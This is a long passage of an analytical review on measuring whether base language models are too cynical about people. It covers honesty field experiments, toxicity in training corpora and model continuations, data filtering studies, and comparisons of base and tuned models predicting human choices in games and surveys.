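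The two findings are compatible because one is about the victim and the other is about each bystander. Suppose that 12 people watch a fight and each has an 18% chance of stepping in, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.82¹² ≈ 0.91

So the victim will probably get help even though each bystander will probably do nothing. If a model predicts a 20% chance of help, that could be roughly right as the chance that one particular bystander helps, but far too low as the chance that the victim gets help from anyone.

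Evidence on lying mostly comes from people's own reports. In *The Prevalence of Lying in America* (2010), Kim Serota, Timothy Levine and Franklin Boster asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The average was 1.65, but 60% said they had told none, and about 5% reported almost half of all the lies, or roughly 16 each. It is therefore fair to say both that Americans averaged more than one lie a day and that most reported telling none in the past day. Some respondents presumably gave the wrong number, either deliberately or because they forgot.

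Experiments can detect cheating without relying on confessions. In a typical one, people toss a coin in private and receive money if they report heads. No one can tell whether a particular person lied, but about half the group should have seen tails. If 65 out of 100 people report heads, about 15 of the roughly 50 who saw tails must have lied, which is about 30% of those with a reason to lie.

The results look better or worse depending on how researchers summarise them. *The truth about lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined 565 experiments on dishonesty and found that roughly half of the participants were dishonest in several of the standard tasks. *Preferences for truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of private reports like the coin toss and found that people gave up about three-quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. Both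 can be true partly because many people lie only a little. Someone paid by the number on a die may roll a two and report a four, although a six would pay more. Researchers testing a model have to ask it either how many people cheat or how much they take, and compare its answer with the matching figure.

### The belief that people are getting worse

Public opinion is a particularly poor standard for claims about change over time. In *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert drew on surveys of more than 12 million people. They found that people in at least 60 countries think morality is declining, and that people have thought so for at least 70 years. But people's ratings of their contemporaries' morality hardly changed over the decades. If people had become steadily worse, those ratings should have fallen.

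Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear a lot about strangers' bad behaviour, and that bad memories lose their force faster than good ones, so the past seems kinder than it was. A weakness in their evidence is that people's standards may have changed along with their behaviour. If everyone became slightly less honest and also expected slightly less honesty, their survey answers could stay the same.

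Studies of behaviour are more mixed. In research described in the World Happiness Report, people in 24 American cities helped strangers, for instance by picking up dropped papers, 53% of the time in 1994 and 49% in 2005. In another study, researchers left stamped letters in public places, and Americans posted about 10% fewer of them in 2011 than in 2001, with no clear change in Canada. But Americans became more cooperative in experiments between 1956 and 2017, while trust measured in surveys fell. Worldwide, 58.8% of people said in 2024 that they had helped a stranger in the past month, compared with 50% in 2017 to 2019, though these figures are self-reported.

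A corpus may well contain complaints about moral decline from every decade it covers, so predicting more of them would be reasonable for a base model trained on it. If the model writes that people were more honest fifty years ago, it is repeating a common belief that the evidence generally doesn't support. Underestimating how many people are honest now is a different error and needs a separate test.

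### Which people, and which act

China had the lowest reporting rate of the 40 countries in the wallet experiment. Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement*, objected that an employee might keep a wallet safe for its owner without sending an email. They repeated the experiment in China and also checked whether they could recover the wallets. The email rate was similar to the original one, but the recovery rate was much higher. A Chinese news report, NetEase's *中国人诚信度排名垫底?*, puts the email rate at 27.4% and the recovery rate at 77.8%.

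If those figures are right, a model's estimate that 50% of Chinese employees would act honestly would be about 23 points too high by one measure and 28 points too low by the other. FORRT's *Civic honesty around the globe*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as mixed. Tannenbaum, Marechal and Cohn replied that the claim that people in more collectivist places express honesty by keeping wallets safe rests on a statistical error. That dispute is about why employees kept the wallets, so the gap between the two measures remains.

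Which people were studied matters just as much. The example wallet sentence is about a stranger, but Cohn and colleagues tested employees at public counters, who may have felt that looking after lost property was part of their job. The Toronto experiment is closer to the example but covers only one city. A model could be right about one group and wrong about the other.

It is better to name a place in the prompt, because wallet return rates differ between countries. In the World Happiness Report's comparison, the rate was 81% in Sweden, Denmark and Norway and 47% in the other countries. A forecast of 65% for a city in an unnamed country would be 16 points too low for the first group and 18 points too high for the second. The researcher could average over the world's population, or over the places where the people who wrote the corpus live, but these averages give different values of r.

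The wallet study covered 40 countries, but research assistants usually visited only the five to eight largest cities in each, so the results may not apply to villages. Laboratory studies are even narrower. Cohn and colleagues note that most experiments on honesty rely on people from rich Western democracies, who play for modest sums and know that researchers are observing them. Larger sums made people more likely to try to return a wallet, so small stakes don't necessarily make people look better. But $94.15 is a small temptation compared with an inheritance or a false tax return, and none of these experiments shows what people do when they would lose their job for being honest.

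### Models that have read the studies

Many of these studies are famous, so a model's training data may include them. If a researcher describes the wallet experiment and the model answers 72%, it may be reproducing the published result. The forecast would be correct, but it would not show how the model would predict people's behavior in situations no published study covers, which are most of the situations its users will ask about.

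A model may also remember a result without using it elsewhere. It might give the correct figure when a prompt looks like a research summary, but write short stories in which people who find lost money usually keep it. Base models adapt to the genre of the prompt, so a good score on published experiments may be weak evidence of the model's default picture of people.

A model may predict people's behavior poorly even if its training data includes the studies used to test it. GPT-4 overestimated giving in dictator games, and Capraro and colleagues found the same error when they looked only at papers that were online before 2021, when the model's training data ended. They found no significant difference in its accuracy between older and newer papers, which makes it less likely that GPT-4 was simply recalling the results.

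Researchers can reduce the problem by using experiments that finished after a model's training data ended, or by running new ones. With an open corpus such as Olmo 3's, they can also search for the original papers and news articles about them. Changing the wallet to a lost umbrella would take less work, but researchers wouldn't know how often people return umbrellas without running that experiment too.

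### Requirements of a fair test

The choice of situations can determine the result of the test. A set of street conflicts and lost wallets containing money would make people look better than a set of prisoner's dilemmas and private coin tosses. Researchers should therefore choose studies by a rule that ignores how well people behaved in them, such as taking every field experiment on honesty from a certain period.

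The question put to the model should match the study in its details. For the wallet experiment, it should ask whether an employee at a public counter in a named country, handed a wallet containing a stated sum of money, would email the owner within 100 days. "Would most people be honest?" has no observed answer, so a gloomy reply to it can't count as an error.

To test a base model, the researcher should sample complete stories in several genres without lowering the temperature. People who don't know the purpose of the test should then record each character's conduct and motive separately. A tuned model can give a forecast directly, but it should also complete the same stories.

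Finally, there have to be enough continuations and enough people. If a researcher samples n continuations and compares them with the behaviour of N people, the standard error of the signed error is approximately

√( m(1 − m)/n + r(1 − r)/N )

Suppose m and r are both close to 50% and N is 400, roughly the number of wallets in a typical country in the study by Cohn and colleagues. With 100 continuations, the 95% margin is about 11 points in either direction, so a model that seemed 8 points too harsh might not be too harsh. With 400 continuations, the margin falls to about 7 points. More continuations can't reduce it below about 5 points, because the country's true rate is known only to within that margin.

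## How much hostile text the corpora hold, and what toxic output shows

Much of the research on hostile text in training data concerns toxicity rather than cynicism. Researchers have counted toxic pages in several corpora and measured how readily base models write toxic text. Their results are good evidence that base models copy the manner of their training text, but concluding that the models expect too little of people requires several more inferences.

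### The RealToxicityPrompts experiment

Gehman and colleagues studied how readily base models produce toxic text. They started with OpenWebText, an open imitation of OpenAI's GPT-2 corpus. OpenWebText contains about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers split the pages into sentences and scored them with Perspective API, an automatic classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. The score estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is toxic, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as toxic.

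They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, 100,000 in total, cut each sentence in half, and used the first halves as prompts. The classifier scored the prompts without the second halves and rated about 22,000 as toxic and 77,000 as harmless. Each model then wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt.

The models were GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, and CTRL. OpenAI had trained GPT-1 on books. CTRL lets the user choose a type of text, and the researchers tested it twice, once set to web text and once to Wikipedia. They reported two measures. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among the 25.

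| Model | Expected maximum, harmless prompts | Toxicity probability, harmless prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| CTRL (web) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| CTRL (Wikipedia) | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.82 |

Toxic prompts led to more toxic text from every model. Prompts can also outweigh other influences, such as CTRL's Wikipedia setting. Without a prompt, that setting made CTRL much less toxic than the other models, but with prompts from web pages it was nearly as toxic as they were.

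The training text also affects toxicity. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 of the least toxic documents in OpenWebText, and its toxicity probability for harmless prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.23. Training it on the most toxic documents instead raised the probability to 0.77. Preventing the original GPT-2 from writing any word on a list of obscenities lowered it only from 0.48 to 0.43.

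For 327 prompts, every model produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more for toxicity, even the versions of GPT-2 that the researchers had tried to make milder. Some of these prompts were toxic themselves, but the harmless ones often ended with an opening quotation mark or the words "full of". Completing "full of" with an obscenity shows that a model has learned a common phrase, which tells us very little about whether it has absorbed a cynical view of human nature.

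### What the worst of 25 continuations measures

It would be easy to read GPT-2's score of 0.48 as saying that about half of what it writes is toxic. But the measure counts a prompt if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic. If every continuation has the same probability p of being toxic, the probability of at least one in 25 is

1 − (1 − p)²⁵

This equals 0.48 when p is about 0.026, so a model could get GPT-2's score even if more than 97% of its continuations were harmless.

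In reality, some prompts are more likely than others to lead to toxic text, so the average rate is higher than 2.6%. At the other extreme, a model that always wrote toxic text for 48% of the prompts and never for the rest would also score 0.48, and 48% of its continuations would be toxic. The score is therefore compatible with any average rate from 2.6% to 48%.

The calculation is more informative when the model writes without a prompt, because every text then starts from the same point. Without a prompt, GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.33, which implies that about 1.6% of its short texts were toxic. The probability fell to 0.09 after the extra training on mild documents and rose to 0.93 after the extra training on toxic ones, which implies rates of about 0.4% and 10%.

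A worst-case measure also rises with the number of attempts. In 100 texts written without a prompt, GPT-2's highest toxicity score averaged 0.65, and most of the models passed 0.9 within 1,000 texts. The measure is useful to a company that will run a model millions of times and wants to avoid even one abusive message, but it is much less useful for finding out what the model usually writes.

The harmless prompts were also unusual. Gehman and colleagues chose the 100,000 original sentences so that half were toxic, because they wanted enough toxic text to study. Since only 50,000 sentences could have been harmless as a whole, at least 27,272 of the 77,272 harmless prompts, or more than a third, must have been the first halves of toxic sentences. A base model that continued one of these prompts with something toxic was doing what its training rewards, because the original writer had done the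 same.

### Toxic pages and news in web corpora

By the same classifier, 2.1% of the documents in OpenWebText were toxic, compared with 4.3% of those in OpenAI's own corpus for GPT-2, even though OpenAI had excluded pages from a list of offensive Reddit communities. Gehman and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of online content is abusive, and suggest that the two corpora may simply reflect how much toxicity there is online. The rate was higher in the books that GPT-1 learned from, where 9.1% of a random sample of sentences were toxic. This may explain why GPT-1 had the highest scores in the experiment.

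At least 3% of the documents in OpenWebText were pages shared in communities that Reddit later banned or restricted, and these were more toxic than the rest. News sites with poor accuracy ratings supplied fewer articles to the corpus than better-rated sites, but a larger share of their articles were toxic.

More recent corpora mostly come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni to classify a million pages from Common Crawl and a million from each of two cleaned versions of it, C4 and FineWeb. Their definition of "toxic" is broader, covering pornography and pages that promote hatred, misinformation, self-harm or crime. They called a page "topical" if it discussed one of these subjects without promoting harm, such as a news report about a riot or a suicide prevention website.

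| Corpus | Toxic, all subjects | Topical, all subjects | Toxic, hate and violence | Topical, hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

More than half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl were sexual, and only about one in twenty promoted hatred or violence. FineWeb had nearly as many toxic pages as Common Crawl, while C4 had about half as many.

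Topical pages are more relevant to cynicism, and their share was three times as high in FineWeb as in Common Crawl. Mendu and colleagues explain that the filters for C4 and FineWeb remove many shopping sites, so news, health and law make up more of what is left. In FineWeb, civil pages about hate and violence outnumber hateful ones by roughly twelve to one. A corpus can therefore become more polite while a larger share of it deals with bad conduct, and a count of toxic pages would not show that change. The change doesn't make the corpus cynical, since a page about preventing suicide may describe people kindly.

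Other studies of Common Crawl also suggest that news has more influence than online arguments. Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Data Everywhere*, classified the documents in more than 90 snapshots of the archive. Over 65% were homepages, news articles or blogs, while conversations were rare. They also found that pages on "sensitive subjects" had the third-highest share of high-quality writing of any subject area, because most were well-written news articles on topics such as war and protests. Filtering for good writing may therefore keep a great deal of text about people harming each other.

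Quality filters also change the mix of writers in a corpus. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. They found that one popular filter, which selects pages for their educational value, favours much the same topics and formats as a mixture designed to improve performance on an exam-style test. That mixture contained more science, history and health, and more academic writing and question-and-answer forums. Another filter selects text that resembles a collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. If a base model's expectations depend on who wrote its corpus, filters like these could change them without anyone intending it.

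There is less evidence on how the web has changed. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, rebuilt C4 from snapshots of Common Crawl taken between 2013 and 2022. The later versions were slightly less toxic and more positive in tone, although a quality classifier gave them lower scores. The changes in toxicity and tone don't fit the idea that the web is steadily becoming nastier, but both measure only how people express their views.

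Toxicity rates can also be a misleading measure of how writers and speakers view people. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, examined a corpus designed to resemble the language a child encounters, with transcripts of adults talking to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia articles. A classifier rated 3.12% of its sentences as toxic, compared with 0.95% in a corpus of Wikipedia articles and books. The difference probably doesn't mean that people who talk to children have a lower opinion of humanity than people who write encyclopedias.

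### Errors in the classifiers

Estimates of toxicity depend heavily on the method. Longpre and colleagues removed every C4 document that Perspective API scored above 0.5, which was 24% of the data. Mendu and colleagues rated only 2.1% of C4 as toxic, despite using a broader definition. The estimates differ partly because Longpre and colleagues used a version of C4 that still contained pages with obscene words. Toxic documents are also longer than average, so they make up a larger share of the text than of the pages.

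Web pages thousands of words long are also difficult to score, because developers trained Perspective API on short comments. Mendu and colleagues tested it by dividing each page into passages of 500 characters and using the highest score. This method makes the classifier more likely to flag long pages by mistake. If it has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each passage, it has an 18% chance of wrongly flagging at least one in a page of twenty. Taking the worst of 25 continuations has the same effect.

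In that test, on 491 pages that experts had labelled, Perspective API found only 51% of the toxic pages, and 80% of the pages it flagged were toxic. An estimate of the total can be close to correct even when the classifier makes many mistakes. If 4% of pages are toxic, and a classifier finds half of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others, it will flag 3.9% of all pages, but nearly half of those will be harmless.

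The mistakes affect some writers more than others. Gehman and colleagues cite research showing that toxicity classifiers overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority, such as "I'm a gay man", and of African American English, partly because they rely too much on particular words. In their own data, Perspective API tended to give higher toxicity scores to text that more closely resembled African American English, with a correlation of 0.16 for the prompts, which were the first halves of sentences, and 0.21 for the second halves. They warn that filtering a corpus by these scores could remove a disproportionate amount of writing by African Americans.

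Such errors could also change how a corpus portrays people. A filter might remove a man's fond account of his brother's wedding because it mentions both grooms, while keeping a report of an attack on a gay couple because its language is neutral. The corpus would then contain fewer accounts of ordinary kindness among gay people but just as many of violence against them. No one seems to have measured how often this happens.

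GPT-4 Omni did better overall, finding 79% of the toxic pages in the expert-labelled set, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. It did worse on hate and violence, where it found 61% and 73% of its flags were correct. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to pages that report a hateful statement or a violent act without endorsing it. Telling such reports apart from writing that is itself hostile is central to the question of cynicism, and it seems to be one of the hardest distinctions for a classifier to make.

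### Disputes over filtering

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and another large corpus, the Pile. Filtering out toxic text made models produce less of it, but also made them worse at recognising it. Removing the C4 documents that scored above 0.5 for toxicity lowered average performance on question-answering tests by 2.0%. A stricter threshold of 0.3 removed 39% of the data and lowered performance by 2.7%. They note that part of the loss may come from having less text to train on.

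Filtering for quality had the opposite effect. Removing the 9% of C4 that the quality classifier rated lowest improved performance on the question-answering tests by 2.5%, but quality filtering also made models more toxic. One reason may be that toxic documents received higher quality scores on average than mild ones. Books are the clearest example, as they had the most profanity and sexual content of any source in the Pile, and some of the best writing. However, removing the highest-quality documents also made models more toxic, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

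Removing whole sources gave more intuitive results. Taking out books lowered a combined measure of toxic output by 6.2%, and taking out Wikipedia raised it by 4.2%. Wikipedia makes up only about 2% of the Pile, so a small amount of polite text can apparently make a model's output noticeably less toxic.

Li, Chen and colleagues argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) that developers should sometimes add toxic text to training data. They trained models with one billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% across the models, in steps of five percentage points.

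The base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose, at least up to 20%. On RealToxicityPrompts, the average toxicity score was 31 out of 100 for the model with no 4chan text and 46 for the one with 10%. But the model with 4chan text was easier to correct. The researchers used a technique called steering, in which they located patterns of internal activity associated with toxicity and shifted the model away from them as it wrote. With mild steering, the scores fell to 25 for the model without 4chan text and 20 for the one with it. The gap was larger after preference tuning, with scores of 30 and 13.

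Li and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly from other things, so developers can suppress it without affecting much else. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained on 4chan text than from that of a model trained without it. Adding more than 10% 4chan text made the steered models more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered model trained without any.

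Their claim to have definitively answered whether developers should filter out toxic text seems too strong. They trained their models on at most 25.7 billion tokens, less than half a percent of Olmo 3's main corpus. They also treated C4 as almost completely clean, and 4chan differs from it in much more than toxicity. The strongest steering gave the lowest toxicity but made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on 4chan.

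Their experiment shows that a polite tuned model may have been built from a very rude base model. The same could be true of cynicism, but we can't infer this from their results because they tested only toxicity and general abilities. They didn't test the models' views of human nature, such as whether they expected a stranger to return a lost wallet.

### Tests of newer base models

The models in the original experiment are now very old. For a newer test, HAVOC, Mendu and colleagues took 10,376 passages from web pages and used six base models from 2024 to continue them. The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families and had 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each generated one 200-token continuation per passage, choosing the most likely token at every step, so the results do not depend on the worst of many attempts.

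Overall, 26.7% of the continuations were toxic in the broad sense that Mendu and colleagues use. The rate was 76% when the passage was toxic and 12% when it was not. But the researchers chose where to cut each passage to make toxic continuations as likely as possible, so 12% is not an estimate of the rate for ordinary text. With the older prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the same models produced toxic continuations of non-toxic passages only about half as often.

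The results varied little between models, which suggests that toxic degeneration was still common in base models in 2024. They don't show whether it has become less common since. Li and colleagues note that fewer people now use base models directly, so developers may have less reason to test them this way.

One of the HAVOC examples comes unusually close to cynicism. According to the passage, until recently only manufacturers had studied the safety of microwave ovens, and they had an interest in giving a positive account. A Gemma model continued the passage with the claim that the manufacturers didn't want to examine the harm to food and health. GPT-4 Omni labelled this toxic, presumably as health misinformation. The continuation is polite, but it accuses a group of people of putting their own interests above everyone's safety. The broad definition of toxicity caught this cynical claim only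 because it was about health, and the passage had already raised the suspicion before the model continued it.

### From toxicity to cynicism

Toxicity scores measure how something is said, so a filter based on them could remove an affectionate sentence such as "You soppy old bastard, you sat up all night with next door's sick dog" and keep a cynical one such as "Neighbours who offer to help will generally expect something in return".

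Some toxic text is cynical, of course. "They're all lying bastards" is both rude and pessimistic about people's honesty. If toxic text generally describes worse conduct than other text does, it will make the corpus darker. But the effect may be small, because there is so little of it. Let t be the share of a corpus's accounts of lost wallets that are toxic, and let c_toxic and c_other be the shares of toxic and other accounts in which the finder returns the wallet. Then the share of returns in the whole corpus is

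c = t × c_toxic + (1 − t) × c_other

Suppose that 4% of the accounts of lost wallets are toxic, and that the finder returns the wallet in 70% of the others. Even if every toxic account ended in theft, the overall return rate, c, would be 67.2%, only 2.8 points lower than without them. If toxic pages were three times as likely as other pages to describe a lost wallet, toxic accounts would make up 11% of the total and lower c by 7.8 points.

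Polite text can have just as much effect. Suppose instead that the corpus contains no toxic accounts, but 10% of its accounts are crime reports in which only 40% of finders return the wallet. If the figure is still 70% in the rest, c is 67%. These civil reports lower c slightly more than the toxic accounts did in the first case, even though many of their finders are honest. A developer could remove every rude sentence from such a corpus without changing c.

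This calculation describes the corpus, and a model's output may not match it exactly. A small amount of vivid text might affect a model more than its share of the corpus suggests, as Wikipedia seems to have done in the experiments by Longpre and colleagues. A model might also learn to predict worse conduct only when continuing abusive text.

Toxic degeneration shows that base models reproduce the registers in their training text, the styles of language people use in particular settings. Gehman et al. and Li et al. each changed the training text, and the amount of toxicity in the output changed with it. Models also respond to the register of the prompt. GPT-2, for instance, produced more profanity after prompts that contained it. These findings support the claim that models follow their corpus at least in style, and give some reason to suspect that they also follow it in how they predict people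 will behave.

But a model can copy a register much more easily than it can learn how people behave. Swear words appear directly in the text, and a model can learn which words tend to occur near them without learning anything about honesty. To estimate how often strangers return wallets, it has to generalize from many kinds of writing, and its estimate could be too high or too low however well it copies the register.

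Researchers could test whether the two are correlated by collecting continuations from base models and asking people to record both the toxicity of the language and the conduct it describes. The continuations would have to be longer than those in RealToxicityPrompts, because 20 tokens are rarely enough to show what happened to the wallet, even if they may be enough for an insult.

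## What base models expect people to do

Few researchers have studied how base models predict people will behave, rather than how the models' text is written. The largest study tests how accurately base models predict people's choices in economic games, but does not report whether the models' errors make people out to be worse or better than they are. Other studies compare base and tuned models on survey answers, word preferences and short completions. No published study seems to have compared how often a base model predicts that people will behave well in everyday situations with how often they actually do.

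### Predicting players in repeated games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested 120 pairs of models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game. Each pair consisted of a base model and a tuned model from the same developer.

In the bargaining games, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, which often lost value with each round. In the negotiation games, a buyer and a seller haggled over a price. In the persuasion games, a seller who profited from every sale described a product to a buyer, who had 20 rounds to learn whether the seller was honest. The fourth kind consisted of ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and a game called Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. The opponents were all language models, though the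 players did not know this for certain.

For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history of the game, followed by the start of a line recording what the player chose. They then read off the probability of each possible choice as the next word. If a model gave "accept" a probability of 0.63 and "reject" 0.27, for example, its predicted chance of acceptance would be

0.63 / (0.63 + 0.27) = 0.70

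The model doesn't have to write anything, so the method works in the same way for base and tuned models.

The researchers scored each model by the correlation between these probabilities and what people chose. The base model had a higher correlation than the tuned model in 213 of 235 comparisons. The split was 75 to 4 in bargaining, 32 to 4 in persuasion, 25 to 1 in negotiation and 81 to 13 in the fourth group. These totals leave out pairs in which either model gave less than 80% of its probability to the possible choices, and pairs in which both models had correlations below 0.3. With those pairs included, the base model had the higher correlation in 380 of 480 comparisons.

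The result does not seem to depend on the prompt's format. Base models won about five times as often as tuned models, both when all models received plain text and when all received the chat format that only the tuned models had trained on. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won at least about 92% of comparisons with each of ten prompt wordings, including a request to predict what a person had decided and a description of a selfish player.

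For the larger Olmo 3 base model, the correlation was 0.44 in bargaining and 0.48 in the fourth group of games, compared with −0.14 and 0.16 for its tuned counterpart. The negative correlation means that the tuned model tended to give acceptance a slightly higher probability when people rejected the offer. But even the base models were not very accurate. Their correlations rarely reached 0.5, which would account for only a quarter of the variation in people's choices.

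### Where tuned models predict better

Tuned models did better at the start of a game. In the first round of bargaining, they won 61 comparisons to the base models' 32. They also had small leads in the first rounds of negotiation and persuasion, though these could easily be due to chance. From the second round on, the base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

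Tuned models also won when there was no history to consider. The researchers tested 71 pairs on 2,416 games in which the players meet only once, using about 93,000 human decisions, and the tuned models won 57 to 14. In 1,001 choices between two lotteries, which involve no other player, they won 62 to 28.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training moves a model's predictions from what people do toward what they ought to do. This would make the predictions more accurate in simple situations, where people often make the textbook choice, but less accurate in longer games, where people also bluff, return favours and take revenge.

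As evidence, they compared predictions for the one-shot games with the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. People's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium. The average correlation was 0.41 for the tuned models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models'.

The one-shot result is less secure than the result for repeated games. In the paper's appendix, the correlations between the models' predictions and people's choices in the one-shot games are all between −0.13 and 0.16. If those figures are right, neither kind of model predicted these games well, and the rule about correlations below 0.3 should have excluded every pair. The lottery results do not have this problem, since many of their correlations are above 0.6.

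What people "ought to do" in a game can differ from what kind people do. In a prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to refuse to cooperate, so a model whose predictions are closer to the equilibrium expects less cooperation.

### Accuracy without direction

Shapira and colleagues point out that post-training rewards answers people approve of, such as cooperative and fair ones. If this explains the tuned models' errors in long games, those models probably expect too much cooperation, while the base models better anticipate retaliation. But the paper does not report how much cooperation or retaliation either kind of model predicted, so we cannot tell whether this happened.

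The correlations cannot show whether a model is too cynical about people. Suppose players cooperate 60% of the time after an opponent has cooperated and 20% of the time after a betrayal. A model that predicts 40% and 0% is too cynical, and one that predicts 80% and 40% is too charitable, but both have the same correlation with the players' choices.

The researchers could calculate the signed error from the probabilities they already have, separately for rounds that followed cooperation and rounds that followed betrayal. A base model that expected too much retaliation would have a negative error after betrayals, even if its average prediction across all rounds was correct.

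The only direct sign of which way base models lean comes from a much smaller test. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, gave the base version of Llama 3 8B a repeated prisoner's dilemma and compared the probabilities of the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". Nearly all the probability went to "Cooperate". In a later run, the tuned version gave "Cooperate" only 39%. People cooperate well below 100% of the time, at rates that depend on the circumstances. In the human data used in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time when partners changed.

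Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest, but did not test, that the base model absorbed this tendency from human writing, which they describe as mostly cooperative in tone. If they are right, this counts against the view that web text makes base models cynical. The tuned version of the model was less cooperative, which goes against the usual assumption that post-training makes a model nicer.

However, the test involved one base model, and the prompt told it that it was a rational agent trying to maximise its own winnings. The test therefore measured the model's own move in a game, which could differ from its prediction of what a person would do. The option labels may also have caused the effect. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels, the tuned models they tested no longer showed it. A base model could similarly favour "Cooperate" because the word is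 common and pleasant, without having learned anything about how often people cooperate.

### Survey answers and values

Surveys could provide better evidence about what a model expects of people in general. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short descriptions of real World Values Survey participants in 12 countries and had the models answer six of the survey's questions as each person would. Ziaei tested the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and three successive stages of Tulu 3, a post-trained version of it.

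The base model gave the person's actual answer 50.3% of the time. The first stage of post-training, instruction tuning, raised this to 51.2%, still below the 52.6% a model would get by always choosing the most common answer to each question. Instruction tuning had a much larger effect on the variety of answers, reducing their standard deviation from 1.22 times that of people's answers to 0.59 times. The later stages hardly changed this ratio.

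This could matter for measuring cynicism, because a tuned model might give almost everyone a typical person's attitude and leave out the most and least trusting people. But the base model's wider spread could come from guessing instead of reflecting real differences between people. Its answers were further from people's real ones on average (1.12 steps on the answer scale, compared with 0.93 after instruction tuning).

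The study can't show how trusting the base model expects people to be, because the descriptions already included each person's level of trust. One describes a 68-year-old Australian man as "generally trusting of others and open to strangers", so the model needs only that description to answer a question about his trust. A better test of its default would leave trust out of the descriptions and compare the model's average answer for each country with the real average.

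Christian and colleagues found that the Gemma and Llama base models differed in how they ranked words about relationships and achievement, and that this difference also appeared in the tuned versions. They compared tuned Llama and Gemma models of different sizes in 21 combinations. In all 21, the Llama model leaned more toward "Freedom" and the Gemma model more toward "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size. If base models also differ in how honestly they expect people to behave, post-training might leave that difference in place, but no one seems to have checked.

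### Completing sentences about people

A base model's usual task is to continue text, so some researchers have prompted one with the start of a sentence about people. *Data Augmentation for Modeling Human Personality* (2023) includes examples from GPT-2 and GPT-3. After "People are selfish", GPT-2 wrote "I don't think we are selfish." After "People are violent", a GPT-3 model wrote "People are not moral. People are amoral. People are depraved." It then attributed these words to a senator who was optimistic about the Republican Party.

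The senator example shows why a single completion is weak evidence of how a model views people. The model had begun writing a news story about a speech, and the bleak opinion belongs to a character in that story. The prompts also already contained an accusation, so they could not show what the model would write about people by default.

*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023) used more neutral openings and many more samples. The study collected 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are" from each of 56 base and tuned models, and used a classifier to label each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. In the pooled results, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are".

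Hu and colleagues also applied the same measure to sentences from four web corpora, including C4 and the Pile, where the differences were 68% and 69%. Most of the models did not differ significantly from the corpora. Compared with base models of the same size, tuned models were less negative about "they" but no less positive about "we".

This comes somewhat closer to measuring cynicism than a toxicity score does, and it suggests that base models write about outsiders the way their training text does. But it compares two kinds of sentence, so the result might not change if a model became gloomier about everyone. The classifier also measured only tone, and some of the sentences may not have been about people.

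### Why base models are hard to question

If a base model is asked whether most people can be trusted, its answer could depend more on the layout of the question than on its content. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 multiple-choice questions from a US census survey to 43 base and tuned models. The label "A" biased all of them, and the smaller ones tended to choose it whatever the answer next to it. Reversing the order of "male" and "female" could make GPT-2's answers look like those of a population with far too many women. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) reports that changing the order of the answers moved the responses of Llama 2 13B by an average of 46 points.

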